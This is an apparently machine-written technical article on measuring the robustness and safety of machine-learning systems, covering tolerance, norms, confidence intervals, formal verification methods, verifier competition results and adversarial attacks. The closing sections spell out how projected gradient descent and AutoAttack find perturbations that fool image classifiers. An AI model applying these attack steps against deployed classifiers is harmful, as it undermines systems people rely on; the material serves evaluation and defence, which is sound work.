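# Measuring the robustness and safety of AI systems: adversarial, generalisation, stability and error metrics

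## What robustness and safety mean, and what a measurement must state

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions change in a stated way. Researchers, manufacturers and regulators measure it for image classifiers, diagnostic software, driving systems, language models (programs that generate text) and agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser. Safety concerns how often and how badly a system does harm when it fails. Behind both concerns is a problem that Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, which is that models often reach impressive accuracy under training conditions and then fail in use.

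Suppose developers train a program to label chest radiographs as showing signs of tuberculosis or not, using images from one hospital in Shenzhen. They set some images aside for testing, and the program labels 950 of 1,000 correctly. Its clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered test data, is 95%. This is a reasonable estimate of how the program will do on further images from the same hospital, but it doesn't show a radiologist in the United States whether the program works on other patients and other machines. Image classifiers can learn shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it, that work only until the background changes. Nobody has yet tested whether noise from an ageing detector changes the label, or whether someone with a reason to fake a result could do so by altering the image. The 95% also counts all 50 errors equally, although sending infectious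 people home has very different consequences from calling healthy people back for a second test.

### Robustness of what, and robustness to what

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish a series on neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current systems. The first part, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No finite test could show that a system meets this definition, and no system does if the definition is taken literally. For example, the tuberculosis program fails on a blank film.

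In *Lost in Vagueness*, a study of robustness under European law, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that looser definitions of robustness leave key terms unspecified. Defining a model as robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output leaves open which changes count as small and which output matters. Adding that performance must stay "similar" introduces another undefined term. They conclude that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that anyone who claims it must specify which aspect of performance must hold steady ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what").

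The choice of metric determines what is measured, and metrics are not interchangeable. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children that picks out harmless videos. Precision is the share of the picked videos that are harmless, and recall is the share of all harmless videos that the filter picks. Precision matters more for this filter, because hiding some acceptable videos does less damage than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may prefer recall and accept false alarms.

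On the question of what a system is robust to, Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers built on convolutional neural networks. Both studies report AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The table sorts their comparison by the five pieces of information that must accompany any robustness figure.

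| Item to state | Kidney-cancer classifier | Tuberculosis classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Task metric | AUROC before and after, plus attack success rate | AUROC before and after |
| Perturbation | Six kinds of deliberate attack on tissue images | A change of patient population |
| Size | Three strengths of each attack | No numerical scale |
| Data | Training on The Cancer Genome Atlas, testing on images from Aachen | Training on Shenzhen images, testing on held-out Shenzhen images and a US collection |
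| Tolerance | None listed | None listed |

A perturbation is a specified change to an input or to the operating environment, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Both studies concern disease detection from images, but neither can replace the other. As the "size" row shows, a tester can adjust the strength of an attack but not the size of a natural change such as the move from Shenzhen to the United States.

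Tolerance is the largest loss of performance that still counts as robust. Without it, a fall in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.90 is a description and not a verdict. The draft third part of the standards series, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), requires testers to fix the threshold before the test, with reasons drawn from the task and its setting. The order matters because a threshold chosen afterwards can always sit just above the observed drop. (Who has the authority to set it is a legal matter.)

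Some researchers doubt that a drop in a task metric is the right measure of robustness. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that current evaluations rely on accuracy and similar metrics without a theoretical justification. A simple example supports part of this objection. If a yes-or-no classifier gets 700 of 1,000 answers right both before and after a perturbation, its accuracy has not dropped, but as many as 600 of its answers may have changed.

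### Notation, and the size of a change

Write *f* for the trained model and *x* for an input. The second part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), treats an image classifier as a mathematical function: it takes the pixel intensities, computes a probability for each possible class, and returns the label with the highest one. That label is *f*(*x*). A perturbed input is *x*′ = *x* + δ, where δ lists the change to each number in *x*. A norm, written ‖δ‖, turns that list into a single size, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size the tester allows. The model's answer at *x* withstands all changes up to ε if

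*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

An ε can't be interpreted without its norm, because the choice of norm can reverse which of two changes counts as larger. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The maximum norm, L∞, is the largest single change in the list, and the Euclidean norm, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting every number by 8/255, a faint change, gives an L∞ size of 0.031 and an L2 size of 1.74. Changing just one number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. The second change is therefore about 32 times larger than the first by L∞, but smaller by L2.

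Pixel norms measure some changes poorly. Rotating a photograph of a car by a few degrees can alter most of its pixel values while any viewer still sees the same car, so the change is better measured by angle. ISO/IEC give this example of a local robustness property: if the network correctly labels an image "car", it must also label every rotation of that image within 5 degrees "car". The guarantee applies only to that image. A global property covers all possible inputs, and is easier to specify for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs are individually meaningful quantities, than for a system that takes raw pixels.

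Testers can fix ε and check whether any allowed change alters the answer, or they can search for the smallest change that does. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) writes the second search as finding the *x*′ that minimises *d*(*x*′, *x*) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*). The solution is an adversarial example, and someone has to choose the distance *d* beforehand. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes more generally that the results of a robustness analysis depend strictly on the definitions of "small" and "perturbation", and that every tool for such analysis rests on some human decisions.

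When an attacker makes the change, a threat model states what the attacker may change, by how much, with what knowledge and in how many tries. A white-box attacker can read the network's internal numbers and calculate which pixels to alter. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs and has to find effective changes by trial and error. A classifier may withstand a thousand black-box tries and fail against one white-box calculation, so any report of "accuracy under attack" must include the threat model. Not every system needs a threat model. Tamponi and colleagues say protection against attack is crucial for self-driving cars but may be irrelevant for an epidemiologist's model of how a virus spreads.

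### Shift, stability, sensitivity and consistency

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. An attacker can cause it deliberately, but it also arises from changes in weather, equipment or users (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026, *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*). Data from a different source than the training data are called out-of-distribution.

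The draft third part illustrates the boundary with a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. Poor microphones and background voices are hard conditions inside its intended domain. Austrian German is outside that domain, but testing on it can still inform users without implying that the product was designed for Austria. Shift can also occur when no single input is unusual. Suppose the recogniser gets 95% of men's sentences right and 85% of women's. It scores 90% on equal numbers of each, 93% if 80% are men's and 87% if 80% are women's, even though its accuracy for each group stays the same.

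Stability means giving the same output under a stated perturbation. ISO/IEC suggest adding a random web address to the end of a social-media post and checking that the classifier's output doesn't change. This test is easy to run because it needs no correct answers to compare against, but it can't show whether the outputs are correct. A program that answers "no tuberculosis" to every image is perfectly stable. Sensitivity is how much the output, or the system's confidence in it, changes when the input changes. Testers sometimes want a change. If someone appends a cheerful phrase to a review, a system that rates the tone of texts should become more confident that the tone is positive, or at least not much less confident.

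Consistency is measured by running the same task again with nothing changed. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, and the pass criterion becomes part of the measurement. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports an experiment that altered a model's written reasoning partway through, let the model continue eight separate times, and scored the result by three rules: at least one continuation correct, a majority (five or more), or all eight. If each continuation had an independent 70% chance of being right, a problem would pass the at-least-one rule more than 99.9% of the time, the majority rule 81% of the time, and the all-eight rule 6% of the time.

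### How far chance can move a score

Even with one run and one criterion, a score from a finite test set is an estimate. If the *n* test items are independent random draws from some source and the system gets a share *p* of them right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true share on that source is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the test were repeated many times with fresh items, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true share. For 70% correct on 1,000 items, the square root is 0.0145 and the margin is 2.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 67.2% to 72.8%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urges researchers who test language models to quantify the precision of their results in a similar way before they declare one model better than another.

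The formula is unreliable for small test sets, which are common. For 90% correct on 26 items (in practice 23 or 24 right answers), the margin is 11.5 points and the interval reaches 101.5%, which is impossible. The formula assumes a symmetric bell curve, but the real spread is lopsided when the score is near 100% and there are so few items. The Wilson interval, which includes every true share of correct answers that the observed score would not rule out, runs from about 73% to 97%. The author checklist printed with *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against this kind of symmetric error bar and tells authors to state which source of variation their error bars capture. When a test finds no errors, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, so rare failures need different statistics.

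Robustness figures are often differences between two scores, and a difference can be noisier than either score. Suppose added noise reduces a classifier's accuracy from 70% to 67%. If the testers used a separate set of 1,000 images for each score, the 95% margin of error on the drop is about 4.1 points, so chance could explain it. If they used the same 1,000 images with and without noise, they can count the answers that changed. If 40 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the drop. This result applies only to images from the same source, because the confidence interval doesn't account for how images from elsewhere, such as another hospital, might differ.

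### Safety, and the phrase "technical robustness and safety"

Tamponi and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Neither can be derived from a robustness figure. Suppose two video filters for children each judge 1,000 videos and make 50 mistakes. The first hides 50 harmless videos, while the second lets 50 harmful ones through. When testers dim the picture, compress the files and add noise, both filters make exactly the same mistakes as before. Their performance drop is zero, so both are fully robust to those changes, even though the second is unsafe.

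A driving system that copes badly with fog may still do little harm if it detects the fog and hands control to a person in time. The handover does not improve the system's driving in fog, but ISO/IEC's draft counts it as robustness achieved by organisational means and directs the tester to measure how well the system detects the condition.

European policy combines robustness and safety in one requirement. The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with ethics guidelines as its first task (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). A December 2018 draft drew more than 500 comments, and the group's final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) appeared on 8 April 2019. Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and must meet seven requirements, including "technical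 robustness and safety". To meet this requirement, a system must be resilient and secure, have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, and be accurate, reliable and reproducible, so that people can minimise and prevent unintentional harm.

"Robustness and safety" covers several properties, each of which needs its own test. Security is tested by attacking the system, the fallback plan by checking that the handover works, accuracy by scoring the system on unaltered data, and reproducibility by repeating runs. A product could do well on any one of these and badly on the rest, so calling it robust and safe is uninformative, though the phrase is useful as a list of things to measure.

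### Formal, statistical and empirical methods

ISO/IEC sort the methods by the kind of evidence they produce. Statistical methods involve running the system on specified datasets and computing a reproducible measure, to see whether the measure reaches a target and how much it changes when conditions change. For the tuberculosis program, the measure could be accuracy on 1,000 images with and without detector noise. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds over a whole domain, for instance that no change up to ε alters the label of a given radiograph. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, as when radiologists try the program in a clinic for some months and decide whether its behaviour is satisfactory.

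Statistical and empirical methods differ less than their names suggest, since both observe the system in use. ISO/IEC separate them because empirical methods involve expert judgement, which is partly subjective and which another team may not be able to reproduce. The published second part covers formal methods, and ISO/IEC list the third, on statistical methods, as a final draft awaiting formal approval.

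No method assesses robustness as a whole, so evaluators have to combine the partial indicators that each one supplies. Tests can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, too few to guarantee anything about the rest. Proofs give guarantees, but neural networks have so many possible inputs and internal parameters that approximations are usually necessary. An attempt at a proof can end in a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion.

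## Mathematical proof: certified accuracy and formal verification

Formal verification usually tries to prove that, for a given input *x*, no *x*′ within distance ε changes the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a program that proves this. A verifier is sound if it never labels an unsafe input safe, and complete if it also produces a counterexample whenever one exists. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the input is safe.

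Because a stable answer can still be wrong, certified accuracy counts only the test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier certifies. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the verifier certifies 600 of those, finds a counterexample for 100 and runs out of time on 200. The certified accuracy is 60%. The true robust accuracy, the share of images labelled correctly under every allowed change, is between 60% and 80%, because anywhere from none to all of the 200 undecided images may be robust. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. Adversarial accuracy, the share of images that are labelled correctly and on which an attack found no counterexample, is an upper bound. For new images from the same source, 60% is an estimate of certified accuracy with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

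### Interval bound propagation by hand

The cheapest proof method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with the range of values it could take. Take a network with two inputs and two internal units:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), margin = *h*₂ − *h*₁.

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network gives the right answer when the margin is above zero. At the input (0.5, 0.2) the margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Now let each input move by up to 0.1:

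- *x*₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and *x*₂ in [0.1, 0.3].
- *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies in [0.1, 0.5], and so does *h*₁.
- *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies in [0.5, 0.9], and so does *h*₂.
- The margin is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.0.

A lower bound of zero doesn't rule out a tie, so the method can't certify the input, even though it is safe. Both sums stay positive throughout, so ReLU changes nothing and the margin equals (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which never falls below 0.2. The interval calculation gave a lower bound that was too loose because it paired the smallest *h*₂, which needs *x*₁ = 0.4, with the largest *h*₁, which needs *x*₁ = 0.6. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

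### Tighter bounds, and branch and bound

Linear bound propagation carries formulas in *x*₁ and *x*₂ through the network instead of only ranges. In this example, *x*₁ cancels and the method finds the true minimum of 0.2. A ReLU is harder to handle when its input could be either positive or negative, because no single straight line describes it.

If each input can move by up to 0.19 instead, *x*₁ − *x*₂ ranges from −0.08 to 0.68, and *h*₁ bends inside that range. The verifier replaces *h*₁ with a straight line above the bend, from 0 at the left end of the range to 0.68 at the right. This gives a lower bound of −0.02 on the margin, which is far tighter than the −0.36 from plain intervals, but the answer is still "unknown" because the bound is negative.

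Branch and bound completes the proof by splitting the problem at the bend. Where *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the margin is 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.02. Where *x*₁ < *x*₂, *h*₁ is zero and the margin is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 0.32. These two cases cover every allowed input, so the margin is always positive.

Each uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases, so thirty of them could produce more than a billion. In practice, a verifier stops splitting a case as soon as its bound turns positive. However, Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN. To reduce the number of cases, it improves the bounds step by step with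 gradient ascent (the α part) and includes the conditions of each split in the bound calculation (the β part). It also processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

### Lipschitz constants

A different kind of certificate comes from limiting how steeply a network's scores can change. A function *F* has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than *L* times that distance. For a classifier, *F* is the list of class scores. If both distances are Euclidean, no perturbation with an L2 size below

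(top score − runner-up score) / (√2 × *L*)

can change the label. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls while the runner-up rises.

For the two-unit network, *L* is √2 and the scores at (0.5, 0.2) are 0.7 and 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.4/2 = 0.2. This radius is exact, because the margin falls to zero at *x*₂ = 0, which is 0.2 away. A circle of this radius contains the square in which each input moves by up to 0.1, since the corners are 0.14 away. It doesn't contain the square for moves of up to 0.19, whose corners are 0.27 away, even though branch and bound proved that square safe.

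Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid *L* for a whole network, but it is usually much higher than necessary. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, and the certificate shrinks accordingly, even though the layers may never all amplify the same change. Measuring the steepness at sampled points gives a smaller number but no guarantee, because the sample can miss the steepest point. Researchers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1 and train them to keep the top score well above the others. Brau and colleagues point out that computing the certificate then requires only a single run of the network. Their statement that standard layers have a finite constant excludes attention layers, the central component of language models.

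### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a new classifier *g* from any classifier *f* and proved a guarantee for *g* without analysing the network's interior. To label an image, *g* makes many copies and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. It then runs *f* on every copy and returns the most common label.

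If *f* gives the winning label to noisy copies with probability *p* (above one half), then no perturbation with an L2 size below

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

changes the label that *g* returns. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution: Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 means that 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

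The proof bounds how many votes an attacker could take from the winning class by shifting the image, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible *f* has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For this *f*, a shift of 0.3 lowers the winning class's probability from 0.90 to 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 0.50, where the class is no longer guaranteed a majority. Because this is the worst case over all classifiers, the bound holds for any architecture, and testers can apply it to networks too large for branch and bound.

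Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the tester must estimate it. If the winning label gets 930 of 1,000 votes, the tester can state with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.90, and calculates the radius from 0.90 instead of 0.93. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with a small chance that an unrepresentative sample produced a false certificate. The number of votes also limits the radius. If all 1,000 votes agree, the tester can claim only that *p* ≥ 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all 10,000 of 10,000 votes agree, the radius rises to 1.60.

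The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier *g*, not *f*. A manufacturer that certifies *g* but ships *f*, to avoid running the network a thousand times per image, ships an uncertified product. The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 with a smoothed classifier whose clean accuracy was 67%. At radius 2, they certified 19% with a clean accuracy of 57%.

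### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen verifiers did on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown", and it lost 150 for a wrong result. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, and solved 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 instances in the main track. The table gives its results on six of the 24 benchmarks.

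| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
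| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

"Solved" includes instances where the verifier found a counterexample, so a fragile network can have a high share of solved instances. For the traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN proved no properties. The number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly. The VGG16 properties include changes to a single pixel, which probably leave most ReLUs either always active or always inactive, whereas the transformers contain attention, whose operations are harder to bound than ReLU. The shares also depend on how the proposers chose the instances. For the transformers, they discarded images that a simple method could certify and images on which an attack succeeded, so 61.5% is not the share of ordinary images that a verifier can handle.

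SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant that omits branch and bound, shows how much that technique contributes. It runs an attack and then one round of linear bounds, on a machine without a graphics processor. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982.

Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, NeuralSAT 94 times, nnenum 58 times and α,β-CROWN once. Agate's developer partly blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such failures, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

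These counts can miss errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can catch a false claim of safety only when another tool produces a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, against 123 for the overall winner, and received full points. This could be a real advance or a bug, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. ACT had ten wrong results elsewhere, and the transformer benchmark's proposers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because they had removed most instances with counterexamples. SoundnessBench addresses this problem by including hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, and the winner's one wrong result occurred there. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs along with their verdicts.

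### Certified accuracy beside clean accuracy

For the same competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make them easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200 classes. All radii are measured in the maximum norm, L∞.

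| Data and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

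The guarantee also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The standard CIFAR-10 network trained for radius 8/255 is 26 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the one trained for 2/255. Whether the guarantee is worth that loss depends on whether anyone is likely to attack the system.

The first two rows also show that comparing lower bounds can mislead. At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points higher than the wide network's. If every undecided image turned out to be safe, however, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The verifier left more images undecided for the wide network, so the results don't establish which network is more robust.

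*LipNeXt* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks with a billion parameters that beat earlier certified accuracies on ImageNet by 8% at an L2 radius of 1 and by 3% at 36/255. Poor results on ImageNet had been the main criticism of Lipschitz certificates. The ImageNet figures cannot be compared with the CIFAR-10 ones because the data, the norm and the radius all differ.

### Small radii

A certificate covers only changes within its radius, and the radii are small. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so an attacker who changed all of them equally would use up the L2 radius of 0.64 from the smoothing example by shifting each one less than half of one brightness step out of 255. In a competition benchmark for an indoor robot's camera, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties. These properties cover camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 of a degree, so bumping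 into a table would take the robot outside the certified range.

Verifiers can handle larger natural changes if someone first supplies a model of them. In another benchmark, a generative network produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier proves that the classifier classifies all of them correctly. The proof applies to real slanted handwriting only to the extent that the generator models it accurately.

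The limit of small radii does not apply to the collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, because their properties cover whole regions of flight conditions instead of a small neighbourhood of one example. Verifying a property originally took anywhere from seconds to days. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes each.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network adds up millions of numbers, so two programs that add them in different orders can classify an input differently if its margin is close to zero.

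Earlier competitions tolerated small violations of the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted "counterexample" just outside the permitted region. The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to meet the constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the recomputed output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a rival that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the software.

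The same problem arises when a product ships. ISO/IEC note in their draft third part that adapting a network to particular hardware can change its numerical precision or the order of its operations, and therefore its robustness. They recommend testing the adapted network statistically against the thresholds from the validation stage.

### Properties that nobody can write down

A verifier requires the property to be written as a formula over the network's inputs and outputs. This is easy for "the score for 'car' stays the highest" but not for "the chatbot never produces harmful text", because nobody has a formula that separates harmful texts from harmless ones.

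The sentence-filter benchmark shows how far formal verification has progressed on language. Its two small networks classify sentences from two collections, one for detecting whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human and the other of medical queries. For each test, researchers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it, and converted each variant into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. The test is whether the network gives the right class to every point in the smallest box containing these variants. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

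Neither result carries over directly to text. A paraphrase that the proposers didn't generate may fall outside a proven box. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger network that turns sentences into numbers.

A developer could train a second network to score texts for harm and then prove that the chatbot's score stays low. A benchmark for image generators already uses a similar method. One network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier proves that the requested and estimated distances agree. If the second network misjudges a picture, the proof still holds even though the vehicle is at the wrong distance. A proof about harm scores would likewise not rule out harmful texts that the scoring network failed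 to recognise.

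## Attack experiments on classifiers: adversarial accuracy

When a network is too large to verify, testers can still search for a perturbation that changes its answer. An attack program takes each test image *x*ᵢ, whose correct label is *y*ᵢ, and returns the most damaging perturbation δᵢ it can find with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε. For *n* images,

adversarial accuracy = (number of images for which *f*(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ) = *y*ᵢ) / *n*.

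An image that the network gets wrong without any attack needs no perturbation and counts as an error.

Adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy because, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), a stronger, undiscovered attack may exist. Suppose an attack fails on 600 of 1,000 images, which gives an adversarial accuracy of 60%. If a second attack then changes the label of 50 of those 600, the figure falls to 55%, and further attacks can lower it but never raise it.

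The terms vary between toolkits. *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of the HEART library for testing image models, defines "robust performance" over all test images and "adversarial performance" over only those the model got right before the attack. If a network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and still labels 600 of those correctly after the attack, its robust performance is 60% and its adversarial performance is 67%. The definition above corresponds to robust performance.

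### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write one step of the attack in the L∞ norm as

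δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(gradient)),

where α is the step size. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the limit ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Clip any change larger than ε back to ε, and keep pixel values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

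Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because the L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing even a pixel with a weak effect helps the attack.

The two-unit network from the previous section answers correctly while its margin is above zero, and around the input (0.5, 0.2) the margin equals 2*x*₂. The attack starts from this input, with ε = 0.3, α = 0.1 and the negative of the margin as the loss. Changing *x*₁ has no effect on the margin, so the attack leaves it unchanged. Three steps lower *x*₂ to 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the margin falls from 0.4 to 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so the final answer is wrong. A fourth step would put *x*₂ 0.4 away from its original value, more than ε allows, so clipping returns it to −0.1.

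The main defence, adversarial training, is based on the same procedure. Developers attack each training image and train the network to label the attacked version correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues used 10 steps of 2/255 per image in training, and 40 steps for most of their measurements.

### AutoAttack

A tester who runs PGD has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and poor choices make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, a review of robustness testing, lists its four attacks. Each one covers a weakness of the others:

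- **APGD-CE** is PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss and a step size that shrinks automatically when progress stalls.
- **APGD-DLR** replaces the loss with a ratio: the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by 50 changes no label, but it turns a lead of 4 into 200. The other classes' probabilities then become so small that 32-bit arithmetic stores them as zero, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The ratio stays the same.
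- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within ε.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradient. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error.

An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. Talluri reports that when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models, they found lower adversarial accuracy than originally published in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

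How much further AutoAttack lowers accuracy than plain PGD depends on the network. The first four rows of the table come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) and use 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The last row comes from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which is about a form of adversarial training that needs relatively little compute.

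| Network | Data and ε | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.9% | 62.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.3% | 42.4% |

The difference ranges from 1.6 to 8.9 points, so nobody can correct a PGD figure by subtracting a constant.

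Talluri cites a later method, Margin Decomposition, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Even a stronger attack usually fails on some images where a weaker one succeeds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack with an older one, both of which may alter only a few pixels, but by any amount. Across several CIFAR-10 models, the new attack succeeded in 455 cases where the older one failed, and the reverse happened in 263. A tester who wants the tightest bound on adversarial accuracy should therefore run both and count an image as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under each attack.

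### Smallest perturbations and accuracy curves

The size of the smallest successful perturbation for each image shows how close that image is to being misclassified, which adversarial accuracy at a single ε does not. Suppose a network gets one of five images wrong without an attack, and the smallest perturbations found for the others are 3/255, 6/255, 10/255 and 20/255. Its accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255. These values can be plotted as a curve of accuracy against perturbation size. Since the attack may have missed smaller perturbations, the true curve can be lower than the plotted one but not higher.

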